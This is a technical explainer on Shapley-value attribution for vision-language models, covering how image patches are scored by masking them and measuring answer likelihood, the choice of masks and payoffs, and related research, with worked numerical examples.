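# Shapley-value attribution for vision-language models: scoring image patches by their effect on generation likelihood

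## The question, the model and the Shapley value

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and generates text, such as an answer to a question about a photograph, chart or scanned page. Shapley-value attribution is a way to find which parts of the image the answer depended on. The analyst cuts the image into rectangular patches, hides different sets of them, records the answer's probability each time, and uses these probabilities to calculate one score per patch. The scores form a heatmap when drawn over the image in colour. The scoring rule comes from cooperative game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members.

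In an example from *Patchwise Cooperative Game-based Interpretability Method for Large Vision-language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model is given an image of a man playing frisbee and the question "What sport is this man playing?", and it answers "Frisbee". The answer is correct, but the model could have based it on the disc, the man's posture or the setting, or possibly on nothing in the image. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, point out that if "two" is the most frequent answer to "How many ...?" questions in the training data, a model can get many such questions right without using the image. Asking the model for its reasons only produces more generated text. Parcalabescu and Frank compared the inputs that drove four VLMs' answers with the inputs that drove their explanations, and found that most of these models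 were less self-consistent than text-only language models.

### From pixels to a probability

Most VLMs of this kind have three parts. LLaVA, an open model introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), is a simple example. An image encoder turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors. A projection converts each feature vector into a visual token, which is a vector of the same length as those the language model uses for words. The language model receives the visual tokens and the question's tokens (words or pieces of words) in one sequence and generates the answer one token at a time.

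LLaVA-1.5, the next version, takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, according to *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024). Its encoder splits them into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, so each image becomes 24 × 24 = 576 visual tokens. Newer models keep the basic arrangement but vary the details. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with the same three modules that merges each 2 × 2 block of encoder features into one visual token. The model also feeds features from three levels of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the earlier Qwen 2.5 VL models as placing image vectors in the language model's context just like the vectors of other tokens.

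The attribution method's patches are separate from the visual tokens, and the analyst chooses the patch size. Zhu and colleagues use a 12 × 12 grid, so in an image 336 pixels wide, each patch is 28 pixels wide and covers four of the encoder's squares.

Shapley-value attribution treats the network as a closed box. The analyst changes the image and records the resulting output probability. Inspecting the visual tokens directly, for instance by checking which receive the most attention, has two problems. Attention is the weight with which a transformer mixes one token's information into another's, and inside the encoder it has already mixed information from across the image, so a visual token does not describe its own patch alone. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) also argues that attention weights give an incomplete picture of what a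 prediction depends on, because attention is only one component in a long sequence of nonlinear operations.

That probability exists because a language model does not output a word directly. At every step it outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and a separate rule picks one. Write $I$ for the image, $T$ for the question and $A = (a_1, \dots, a_L)$ for an answer of $L$ tokens. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it, which is also the form that Liu and colleagues use in training LLaVA:

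$$P(A \mid I, T) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(a_t \mid I, T, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}).$$

This number is the generation likelihood. Suppose the model's vocabulary splits "Frisbee" into two tokens, and the model assigns the first a probability of 0.92 and the second, given the first, a probability of 0.98. The generation likelihood is then 0.92 × 0.98, or about 0.90.

To measure a patch's contribution, the analyst needs the likelihood of the same answer under many altered versions of the image. Teacher forcing provides this likelihood. The analyst appends the original answer to the input and multiplies the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer's successive tokens. Because all these tokens are known in advance, one run per altered image gives every probability. If the model instead wrote freely with half the image hidden, it might produce "Soccer" or a full sentence about a man running, and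 the probability of that text would not show how much less likely "Frisbee" has become.

The technique predates its use on VLMs. The documentation of SHAP, an open-source library for Shapley-based explanations, lists a teacher-forcing class that scores a fixed output text. SHAP's *Custom text generation and debugging biased outputs* uses this class on a text-only model to find which nationality in the input sentence makes the word "vodka" more likely in a given reply.

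The analyst can compute the likelihood of any answer, correct or not. If the model had wrongly answered "Tennis", the same procedure would show which patches supported "Tennis". Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) count this as an advantage of *MM-SHAP*, a method for measuring how much a model uses its image and its text, over tests based on accuracy. They note that a model can use the image heavily and still get the answer wrong, in which case an accuracy test would not detect the image's influence.

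### Why one patch at a time is not enough

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a function $v$ that assigns a number to every subset of them. Here the players are the patches, $C = \{C_1, \dots, C_N\}$. A coalition $S$ is the set of patches left visible while the analyst masks all the others, that is, replaces them with something meant to carry no information, such as black pixels. The payoff of the coalition is the generation likelihood of the fixed answer given what remains:

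$$v(S) = P(A \mid I_S, T).$$

With every patch visible, $v(C)$ is the answer's likelihood given the original image. With none visible, $v(\varnothing)$ is its likelihood given the text alone, which is the model's language prior. For "What sport is this man playing?", this prior will not be zero, because the question already narrows the answer to sports.

The way to score a patch with the least compute is to mask only that patch and record the drop in generation likelihood. This method, called leave-one-out, needs one model run per patch, plus one for the full image. It gives misleading scores when the image contains the same evidence twice.

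Suppose an image has two relevant patches, A and B, and either one is enough for the model to produce the answer. The likelihood of the answer is 0.9 when A, B or both are visible, and 0.1 when neither is. Masking only one patch changes nothing, because the other is still visible. Leave-one-out therefore gives both patches a score of zero, even though masking them together would cut the likelihood from 0.9 to 0.1. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) describes the same failure for two internal representations that play an identical role. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) deliberately creates it in an image model by optimising two features until either one alone produces the same output as both together. The failure also occurs naturally in photographs. Neighbouring patches may well belong to the same object, as Cafagna, Rojas-Barahona and colleagues observe in *Interpreting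 Vision and Language Generative Models with Semantic Visual Priors* (2023). If one piece of a dog's face is masked, for example, the rest of the face can still be enough for the answer.

Leave-one-out can also give patches too much credit. If the model needs both patches, so that the likelihood is 0.9 when A and B are both visible and 0.1 otherwise, masking either one lowers it by 0.8. The two scores add up to 1.6, twice the total change in likelihood. Scoring each patch by showing it alone, with all else masked, gives both patches zero in this case and counts the change twice when either patch is enough.

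| | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(A)$ | $v(B)$ | $v(AB)$ | Drop on masking A alone | Gain from showing A alone | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either patch suffices | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| The answer needs both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |

Shapley's remedy is to add the players one at a time, credit each with the resulting change in payoff, and average each player's credit over all possible orders. In the case where either patch alone suffices, there are two orders. If A comes first, it raises the likelihood from 0.1 to 0.9 and gets a credit of 0.8, while B gets none. If B comes first, the credits are reversed. Each patch averages 0.4, and the two values sum to 0.8, the difference in likelihood between the full image and the masked one. The remaining 0.1 comes from the text and is not credited to either patch.

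Patch A has a value of 0.4 even though the answer doesn't need it when B is present. *MinShap* (2026) treats this as a defect when choosing variables for statistical models. In its example, three variables form a chain leading to an outcome. The first adds nothing once the third is known, yet it gets a positive Shapley value from the orders in which it comes first. The Shapley value is not designed to find the smallest set of patches that preserves the answer. Another drawback of averaging is that redundant evidence and jointly necessary evidence get the same scores, as the last column of the table shows.

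### The formula and its four axioms

For $N$ patches the value of patch $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \; \frac{1}{\binom{N-1}{k}} \sum_{\substack{S \subseteq C \setminus \{i\} \\ |S| = k}} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big].$$

The bracket is the likelihood with patch $i$ visible minus the likelihood without it, which is the patch's marginal contribution to one coalition. The inner sum, divided by the number of coalitions of size $k$, is the average marginal contribution to coalitions of that size. The outer sum averages over the $N$ possible sizes, from the empty coalition to the one that contains every other patch.

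This is the same as averaging over orders. In a random order, patch $i$ is equally likely to be in any of the $N$ positions, so the number of patches ahead of it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $N-1$. Given that number, every set of that many other patches is equally likely to be the one ahead. Lundberg and Lee (2017) multiply the two fractions together in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which gives a coalition $S$ the weight $|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!/N!$.

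Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. Here "at random" means that every coalition size is equally likely, not every coalition. Nearly all the sets that can be formed from 143 other patches contain between 50 and 93 members, so an analyst who drew sets uniformly would almost never see what a patch does in a nearly empty or nearly complete image. The Shapley value gives those sizes the same weight as the middle ones. Masking one patch in an otherwise complete image supplies only the term for $k = N-1$, and showing one patch alone supplies only the term for $k = 0$.

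Computing the whole sum is infeasible for a real image. A grid of 144 patches has $2^{144}$ coalitions, about $2 \times 10^{43}$, and each would need its own run of the model. Practical methods therefore estimate the values from a sample of coalitions.

The case for this average over others rests on four properties, which game theorists call axioms. The first is efficiency: the values add up to the whole effect of the image,

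$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi_i = v(C) - v(\varnothing).$$

This equality holds because the gains in any single order add up to $v(C) - v(\varnothing)$, and averaging over orders preserves that total. Many summaries omit $v(\varnothing)$ and give the sum of the values as the model's output. For a VLM, that is wrong by the amount of the language prior.

Symmetry requires equal credit for patches that have the same effect on every coalition. If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every coalition $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i = \phi_j$. The dummy axiom requires zero credit for a patch that has no effect on any coalition. If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$ without $i$, then $\phi_i = 0$. A patch can also score below zero when its presence tends to lower the likelihood, as a tennis racket at the edge of the frisbee picture might.

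Under additivity, a player's value in the sum of two games is the sum of its values in the two games, $\phi_i(v + w) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_i(w)$. Parcalabescu and Frank illustrate this with the two halves of a soccer match. For a VLM, let $v$ be the likelihood of the complete answer "Frisbee" and $w$ that of the complete answer "Ultimate". The model can give only one of them, so $v + w$ is the probability that it gives either, and the heatmap for $v + w$ is the patch-by-patch sum of the two separate heatmaps.

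The Shapley value is the only scoring rule that satisfies all four conditions, a classical result that *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) restates under these names. Leave-one-out treats equal patches equally, gives idle patches zero and adds across games, but it violates efficiency, which is why its scores summed to 0 in one example above and to 1.6 in the other. Lundberg and Lee prove a related uniqueness theorem from a different set of conditions. One of these, consistency, requires that an input's score not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every coalition. Both results take the payoff as given, so they don't determine which mask to use or which number to measure.

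### From game theory to VLMs

Shapley (1953) introduced the value in *A Value for n-Person Games*. It became a central concept of cooperative game theory, and Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, places its applications mainly in economics and politics. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, used it to explain single predictions of a classifier, and in 2017 Lundberg and Lee unified six existing explanation methods in one framework, SHAP. In 2022 Covert and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate the values of all the patches in a vision transformer's input at once, and Parcalabescu and Frank applied Shapley values to image-text models, with image patches and pieces of text as players in the same game. In 2023 Cafagna and colleagues applied the values to captioning. They had the model write a new caption for each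 masked image, and their payoff measured how much its meaning differed from the original caption's, rather than a likelihood. Parcalabescu and Frank's 2024 study extended their earlier method to VLMs that generate text, computing a separate value for every input token's effect on every output token and then averaging. In 2025 Zhu and colleagues used the generation likelihood of the whole answer as a single payoff, with image patches as the only players. Later work varies the players and the payoff. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) applies Shapley values to video-language models, with the raw score of the correct answer as the payoff, while *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses only two players, the whole image and the whole text, so the game is small enough to solve exactly.

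## Setting up the game: patches, masks and the heatmap

To apply the Shapley formula to an image, the analyst has to decide what counts as a player and what it means for a player to be absent. Zhu and colleagues keep both choices simple. They use equal squares as the players and remove a square by multiplying it by zero. Other researchers have chosen differently, and the choice can change which parts of the image score highly.

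### From one answer to one heatmap

The procedure first runs the model on the intact image and holds its answer, here "Frisbee", fixed. A 336 × 336 image has 112,896 pixels, far too many to treat each as a player, so the players are the $N = 144$ patches of Zhu and colleagues' 12 × 12 grid.

A list of 144 zeros and ones, $m = (m_1, \dots, m_N)$, then describes a coalition. A one leaves the patch visible and a zero masks it. The masked image is

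$$I_m = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \cdot C_i,$$

where each patch $C_i$ keeps its place in the picture. Multiplying a patch by zero turns all its pixel values into zeros, which normally means black. Zhu and colleagues do not name the colour, however, and it depends on when the multiplication happens. Preprocessing commonly subtracts an average colour from the pixels before the encoder receives them. A zero inserted after that step stands for the average colour, a dull grey.

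The model receives the masked image with the unchanged question, and teacher forcing gives the likelihood $P(A \mid I_m, T)$. Masking the disc might lower the likelihood of "Frisbee" from 0.90 to 0.35, while masking a corner of the lawn might not change it. Zhu and colleagues collect these likelihoods for 1,000 random masks, then estimate the Shapley values from them using a surrogate and further sampling.

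The result is one number per patch. The analyst arranges the 144 numbers in their grid, enlarges the grid to the size of the image and lays it over the photograph in colour. The heatmap's resolution is still one 28-pixel square, although smooth interpolation can make the coloured area seem to follow the rim of the disc.

The method requires control over the input image and access to the probabilities of a chosen answer's tokens, but not the model's weights, gradients or architecture. Zhu and colleagues applied the same procedure to four models, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and ShareGPT4V. Anyone who can run an open model can obtain the necessary probabilities. A commercial service is insufficient if it returns only text or gives probabilities only for text the model has just written, because teacher forcing has to score a fixed answer.

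### Reading the values

The values are in units of probability. If the likelihood of "Frisbee" is 0.90 for the intact photograph and 0.10 for the fully masked one, the 144 patch values add up to 0.80. An equal split would give each patch about 0.006. A patch with a value of 0.20 accounts for a quarter of the image's total effect.

A positive value means that uncovering the patch makes the fixed answer more likely, on average over coalitions, but the patch may not be enough for the answer on its own. In a heatmap for the wrong answer "Tennis", the disc would probably lower the likelihood and so have a negative value, since it is evidence for a different sport. The heatmap does not identify that sport. To find out which answer a negative patch favours, the analyst has to recompute the values with another answer fixed.

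Near-zero values are harder to interpret because they can arise in different ways. The model may not use the patch, or the patch may raise the likelihood in some coalitions and lower it in others. For example, an outstretched arm could support "Frisbee" when the disc is visible and "Baseball" when the disc is hidden. Evidence spread over a large area also produces small values. If 60 patches of grass together raise the likelihood by 0.12, each gets only 0.002 on average, which may be too small to distinguish from sampling error.

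Colour can also mislead, because many plotting routines stretch each heatmap over the full colour range, making the strongest patch bright red whether its value is 0.2 or 0.002. If the likelihood is 0.90 with the image and 0.88 without it, the image made little difference, yet the heatmap may look as vivid as any other. Printing $v(C)$ and $v(\varnothing)$ beside the heatmap avoids this problem.

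### Squares, encoder features or objects

Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) argue in *MorphoSHAP* that the choice of players deserves as much attention as the scoring rule, because changing the players changes the explanation. They use connected bright or dark shapes as players for image classifiers, but their argument holds for any Shapley game on an image.

A regular grid covers every pixel exactly once, requires no second model and works on pages of text or charts, where "objects" may be hard to define. All patches have the same area, so none gets a high value merely for being larger. The outline of a masked square also doesn't reveal what was underneath.

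A fixed grid also makes positions comparable across images. *Beyond the Vision Encoder* (2025) uses this to study whether VLMs favour certain parts of the picture. It tests composite images in which a key image appears at different positions. The experiment divides each composite into 400 regions, masks them one at a time in white, the background colour, and averages the importance scores. For both models tested, Gemma3n and InternVL3, the important regions moved with the key image. This is a leave-one-out test, not a Shapley game, but the grid would work equally well for one.

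The drawback is that grid lines don't follow the outlines of objects. If a disc sits where four patches meet, its credit is split among them, and each patch also contains some sky. A finer grid would separate the disc from the sky, but halving the patch width quadruples the number of players, from 144 to 576, and makes the values much harder to estimate.

Cafagna and colleagues derive the players from the model's image encoder instead. The encoder's last layer holds a list of activations for each position in a coarse grid. They arrange these activations in a matrix and approximate it by the product of two smaller matrices with no negative entries, a technique called non-negative matrix factorisation. Each factor picks out positions with similar activations. They enlarge each factor's map to the size of the image and apply a threshold to get a region, which becomes a player.

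Cafagna and colleagues found that 8 to 12 such regions were enough. With 11 players there are only $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ coalitions, so the analyst can run the model on all of them without sampling. The regions may not cover the whole image, so one extra player, the leftover mask, contains every pixel outside them.

The regions can also overlap. In a sample of 1,000 images, the overlaps took up 0.77% of the pixels on average, with an average maximum of 2.04%. A pixel in an overlap stays visible if either of its regions is in the coalition, so masking only one region leaves the overlap visible. Cafagna and colleagues tried assigning each overlap to one of its two regions. Most explanations barely changed, but some values shifted unpredictably. In one case, which they describe as cherry-picked, the heatmap for the answer "drinking" changed visibly although the overlap was small.

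The same image shows an advantage that encoder-based regions can have. For the question "What is the subject doing?", the method captured the glass mostly in a single region, while a grid divided it among several squares. However, that grid had only 12 squares, to match the computation needed for the 11 factorised regions. Zhu and colleagues' grid has twelve times as many patches and would locate the glass far more precisely, but its values are estimated rather than exact.

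Some encoder-based regions don't match anything a person would name. In the drinking image, three of the ten factors matched the face, the glass and the shirt, while the others included patterns along edges and corners. The regions also differ in size, which could favour large ones. Cafagna and colleagues checked this by dividing each value by its region's area in 100 explanations. The ranking stayed almost the same, with a similarity of at least 0.9, where 1 means identical.

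This approach has two further drawbacks. First, it requires access to the encoder's activations, so it no longer treats the model as a black box. Second, Cafagna and colleagues multiply each region's Shapley value by the strength of the factor at each point. The resulting shading inside a region reflects the encoder's activations, since the game measured only the effect of the region as a whole.

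### PixelSHAP: whole objects as players

*Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) uses objects as players. A detection model, GroundingDINO, finds the objects, and a segmentation model, SAM, traces their outlines. The frisbee photograph might yield a man, a disc and a dog. If a caption mentions a pedestrian in a street scene with several, the analyst can find out which one the caption depended on. A grid shows this only indirectly, through the patches each person occupies.

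PixelSHAP measures how similar the model's new response is to its original one, so it also works with services that return only text. It first masks each object alone and then masks a sample of combinations, so it needs only slightly more runs than there are objects. To support this shortcut, Goldshmidt cites a 92% correlation between scores from single maskings and exact Shapley values. That figure comes from TokenSHAP, an earlier method whose players are pieces of a text prompt. If two objects in a photograph carry the same evidence, scores that rest mainly on single maskings will give both too little credit, as leave-one-out does.

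Objects are easy to name, but they leave out part of the image. The background and anything the detector missed stay visible in every coalition. If the model recognised the sport from the park, no object gets credit for the park. Its contribution goes into the baseline, $v(\varnothing)$, which is computed on the picture with the detected objects removed and the scenery intact. Cafagna and colleagues avoid this problem with their leftover mask. Goldshmidt treats the quality of the detector as a configuration choice, since users can substitute a specialised one, but the background remains outside the game with any detector.

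Unlike a square, a mask that follows an object's exact outline can let the model recognise the hidden object from its silhouette. A rectangular box hides the silhouette but often covers parts of neighbouring objects. Goldshmidt compromises by using a box that leaves the neighbouring objects visible.

To compare the three masks, Goldshmidt built a test set from COCO, a collection of annotated photographs. OpenAI's GPT-4o received each image with its labelled objects, wrote a question about the image and named the object needed to answer it. The table gives the percentage of questions for which PixelSHAP assigned the highest score to that object.

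| Model | Exact outline | Full box | Box that spares neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.6 | 53.2 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.6 | 58.1 | 67.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.3 | 43.9 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 49.8 | 50.8 | 52.7 |

Always choosing the object nearest the centre of the image scores 37.5%, and always choosing the largest object scores 22.7%. Goldshmidt reports a gain of 23 to 30 percentage points over the central object "across models". That range fits the two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini, but the gain is 12 points for LLaVA and 15 for Llama. The gap narrows further when the target only has to be among the three highest-scoring objects. LLaVA then reaches 83.3%, against 75.9% for the objects nearest the centre.

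The test also measures agreement with GPT-4o rather than faithfulness to the tested model. It counts a success when the top-scoring object is the one GPT-4o considered necessary, whether or not the tested model used it. If LLaVA relied on the table to answer a question about a cup, an accurate attribution would count as a failure. Goldshmidt takes the commercial models' higher scores as a sign that they attend more precisely to relevant objects. That may be right, but the test cannot separate better use of the image from better attribution. GPT-4o is also judged against targets it chose itself.

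A second measure is how much the response changes when the analyst masks the top-scoring object. For GPT-4o, the full box produces the largest change, 30.3, compared with 24.8 for the exact outline, even though the full box finds the target less often. Goldshmidt explains that the box hides more of the picture. A large change after masking is therefore weak evidence that the method found the right object.

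### What to put in place of a missing patch

Deleting a word from a sentence still leaves a sequence of words. Most image models, however, cannot process an image with a missing patch, so the deleted patch has to be replaced with something.

Black is a common mask colour, and it fails most clearly when the evidence is black. Zhu and colleagues ask LLaVA-1.5 for the colour of a dog's nose, and it answers "Black". If the masks are black too, covering the nose replaces one black area with another. The likelihood of "Black" may hardly fall, and the nose would get a low value even though it is the evidence for the answer. If a patch is uniformly black, masking it changes no pixels, so the dummy axiom gives it a value of exactly zero.

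The average colour of the image or dataset usually contrasts less with its surroundings, but it has the same weakness for objects of that colour. Blurring avoids hard edges but leaves some information visible. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) could still roughly make out the subject of images that they had blurred entirely. If the blurred version of a patch already supports the answer, the patch will get too little credit.

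Inpainting fills the masked region with new content that fits the surroundings. Zhu and colleagues use a basic form of it in their deletion tests, replacing each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, but they don't use it in the game itself. A generative model can produce a more natural picture, but it can also restore the evidence that the mask was meant to remove. For example, it might paint a new disc because the man's arm is outstretched, and the original disc's patch would then seem unimportant. The Shapley values would depend on both the inpainting model and the VLM.

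With a vision transformer, a model that processes an image as a set of tokens, the analyst can drop the tokens of the missing patches instead of filling in those patches. Jain and colleagues drop them after adding position codes, so the remaining tokens keep their places in the image. Covert and colleagues get the same effect by blocking attention to the missing patches in every layer.

In a VLM, the analyst has to delete a patch before the encoder's attention layers. If they delete finished visual tokens instead, the remaining tokens still carry information from the missing patch. Deletion is convenient in LLaVA-1.5 because the borders of Zhu and colleagues' patches line up with those of the encoder's squares. It removes the problem of colour, but the input is still not normal, because the language model receives fewer than the 576 visual tokens it usually gets for an image. Deletion also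 requires access to the model's code.

### When the model reacts to the mask

Few pictures in a VLM's training data look like a photograph with half its patches blacked out. The model's output may change because content is missing, or because the picture looks damaged. Jain and colleagues call the second effect missingness bias.

Suppose every black square lowers the likelihood of "Frisbee" by 0.001, whatever it covers, because a damaged picture makes other replies more probable. By additivity, this raises every patch's Shapley value by 0.001. Over 144 patches, the increase is 0.144, or 18% of a total effect of 0.80, and none of it comes from what the patches show. A uniform shift like this would not change the ranking of the patches, but real shifts are unlikely to be uniform, since a black square on snow alters the picture much more than one on a night sky.

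The problem affects Shapley values more than leave-one-out scores, because leave-one-out masks only one patch at a time. Shapley values weight all coalition sizes equally, so half the weight in a patch's value goes to mostly masked images, in which fewer than 72 of the other 143 patches are visible.

Masking also affects the baseline. Even with every patch masked, LLaVA-1.5 still receives 576 visual tokens, which encode a blank picture. The measured $v(\varnothing)$ is therefore the likelihood of "Frisbee" given the question and a blank picture, which only approximates the language prior. If a blank picture makes the model likely to reply that it cannot see anyone, the baseline falls and the patches together get more credit.

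Jain and colleagues measured missingness bias in image classifiers. They took 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 categories, and removed 16-by-16-pixel patches in different orders. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, they painted the patches black. For a small vision transformer, they dropped the corresponding tokens. With half the patches removed, ResNet-50's predictions clustered in a few unrelated categories such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. ResNet-50's predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first, so lost evidence was probably not the main cause. The transformer kept its original prediction much longer, and when the prediction did change, the new category was usually related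 to the old one.

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports the same contrast. Vision transformers classified masked images correctly once the masked tokens were discarded, while ResNet-50 put the images in plausible but wrong categories.

The bias also affects attribution. Jain and colleagues used LIME, an older method that masks random sets of regions and fits a linear model to the outputs. They ran it with eight mask colours and compared the top-ranked regions for each pair of colours. For ResNet-50, the rankings from different colours agreed little more than random rankings would. The researchers also removed each explanation's top regions and counted how often the prediction changed. Removing the regions ranked highest by random explanations changed ResNet-50's predictions about as fast as removing those ranked highest by LIME, so this test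 could not distinguish good explanations from useless ones.

These results do not transfer directly to VLMs, whose image encoders are typically vision transformers. In the most relevant comparison, Jain and colleagues' appendix also tests the transformer with blacked-out pixels instead of dropped tokens. The bias was far smaller than in ResNet-50 but larger than with dropped tokens. Zhu and colleagues' masking of LLaVA-1.5 resembles this intermediate case. Patch size matters little at this scale. In ResNet-50, the bias appeared at every size tested, including 28 by 28 pixels, and weakened only for very large patches.

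A classifier also has a fixed list of categories, whereas a VLM passes the encoder's output to a language model that can comment on the black squares or decline to answer. These possible responses take probability away from "Frisbee", so a robust encoder alone doesn't guarantee a small bias in the likelihood.

Training on masked images can reduce the bias. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half the patches randomly blacked out, its predictions became much more stable under masking. Covert and colleagues consider partial images abnormal inputs even when attention to the missing patches is blocked. They therefore train with random masks, or fine-tune a copy of the classifier so that its predictions from partial images match the original's predictions from full ones. Doing this for a VLM would take a lot of compute, and the heatmap would then describe the retrained model rather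 than the deployed one whose answer someone wants to explain.

An analyst who can't retrain the model still has to choose a fill. Prabhakaran and colleagues compared six fills on three classifiers, using 200 images, half ordinary photographs and half satellite pictures. They measured the average probability of the predicted class as they restored shapes in order of importance (the insertion score, where higher is better) and as they removed shapes in that order (the deletion score, where lower is better).

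| Fill | Insertion score | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour of the image | 0.882 | 0.252 |
| Mid-grey | 0.875 | 0.244 |
| Random noise | 0.852 | 0.197 |
| White | 0.839 | 0.186 |
| Blur | 0.822 | 0.192 |
| Black | 0.786 | 0.337 |

Black scores worst on both measures. The mean colour has the best insertion score, and white has the best deletion score. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute black's poor result mainly to the satellite pictures. The scores are hard to interpret because the same fill is used in both the game and the test. White may have a low deletion score because it yields better values, or because white areas disrupt the classifiers more.

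For VLMs, the closest evidence is Goldshmidt's comparison of masks, in which changing only the mask moved Gemini's success rate from 58.1% to 67.5%. Those masks differed in shape and area, but not in colour. Nobody seems to have published a VLM experiment that keeps the patches fixed and varies only the fill. An analyst can run a small version on the image being explained by computing the heatmap once with black masks and again with the mean colour. A patch that ranks high with only one of the two probably owes its value more to the mask than to its content.

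## Likelihood as the payoff, and its alternatives

After choosing the patches and the mask, the analyst must also choose the payoff, the number that the Shapley value divides among the patches. Zhu and colleagues use the plain probability of the model's own answer. Other researchers use the logarithm of that probability, score only some of the answer's words, or compare texts instead of probabilities. Each choice defines a different game, so the same patches can rank differently.

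### One fixed answer, and the part the text supplies

The likelihood payoff measures support for one fixed text. If masking the disc lowers the likelihood of "Frisbee" from 0.90 to 0.35, the other 0.65 goes to other replies, and the payoff does not record which. The model may have switched to "Soccer" at 0.50, or it may have spread the 0.65 thinly over twenty sports, leaving "Frisbee" as the most probable answer, so a user would see no change. The heatmap is the same in both cases because it shows only how much each patch supports "Frisbee".

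The payoff also depends on the exact wording of the answer. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, LLaVA-1.5 was asked "Can you see the shark's dorsal fin?" and answered "Yes, the shark's dorsal fin is visible". If masking some of the water made the model more likely to answer "Yes, the dorsal fin is visible" instead, the likelihood of the original sentence would fall, and the water would get credit even though only the phrasing had changed. Asking the model for one-word answers largely avoids this problem.

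By the efficiency axiom, the patch scores add up to the difference between the answer's likelihood with the full image and with the fully masked one, so no patch gets credit for the language prior. One of Zhu and colleagues' test images contains blue bananas. Suppose the model is asked for their colour and answers "Blue" with a likelihood of 0.90, against 0.01 for the fully masked image, which leaves 0.89 for the patches to share. For an ordinary bunch, "Yellow" might have a likelihood of 0.95 with the image and 0.85 without it, which leaves only 0.10. The banana patches could be providing the same visual information in both pictures, yet in the second they get about a ninth of the credit. A small total means that the image added little to this answer's likelihood, but the model may still be able to see the colour.

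Strong priors are common enough to matter. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, compared the probability of each model's answer given the original image with its probability given a fully blurred one. For LLaVA-1.5, the probability fell by less than 30% on 25.3% of samples from MMVP, a set of 300 questions about images that CLIP, a widely used image encoder, fails to distinguish. The same was true of 7.5% of samples from MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions that most VLMs fail to answer correctly without the image. For Cambrian, a VLM with several image encoders, the shares were 3.3% on MMVP and 4.2% on MMStar. In a Shapley game that used the same blur as its mask, the patches' values on these samples would sum to less than 30% of the answer's original probability.

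Comparing models requires care because the probability of a whole answer depends on its length. If blurring the image lowers the probability of each of ten tokens by 10%, the probability of the whole answer falls by about 65%. A model that writes full sentences can therefore seem to depend more on the image than one that answers in a single word.

### Probability, log-probability and log-odds

Taking the logarithm of the likelihood looks like a harmless change of units, since it never changes which of two coalitions has the higher payoff. It can still change which of two patches has the higher Shapley value. Suppose an image has three patches, with these likelihoods for the fixed answer:

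| Visible patches | none | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Natural log | −4.61 | −3.91 | −2.30 | −2.30 | −1.61 | −0.11 | −0.36 | −0.05 |

With three players, the Shapley formula gives a weight of 1/3 to a patch's effect on the empty image, 1/6 to its effect alongside each single other patch, and 1/3 to its effect when both others are visible. With probability as the payoff,

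$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.01) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.10) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.80) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.25) = 0.237,$$

$$\phi_B = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.09) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.18) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.60) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.05) = 0.177.$$

With the natural log as the payoff, ratios replace differences:

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{3}\ln 2 + \tfrac{1}{6}\ln 2 + \tfrac{1}{6}\ln 9 + \tfrac{1}{3}\ln \tfrac{0.95}{0.70} = 0.81,$$

$$\phi_B = \tfrac{1}{3}\ln 10 + \tfrac{1}{6}\ln 10 + \tfrac{1}{6}\ln 7 + \tfrac{1}{3}\ln \tfrac{0.95}{0.90} = 1.49.$$

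A and B have changed places. The table below gives all the values, including those for a third payoff, the log-odds.

| Payoff | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.237 | 0.177 | 0.527 | 0.94 |
| Natural log | 0.81 | 1.49 | 2.25 | 4.55 |
| Log-odds | 1.80 | 1.97 | 3.77 | 7.54 |

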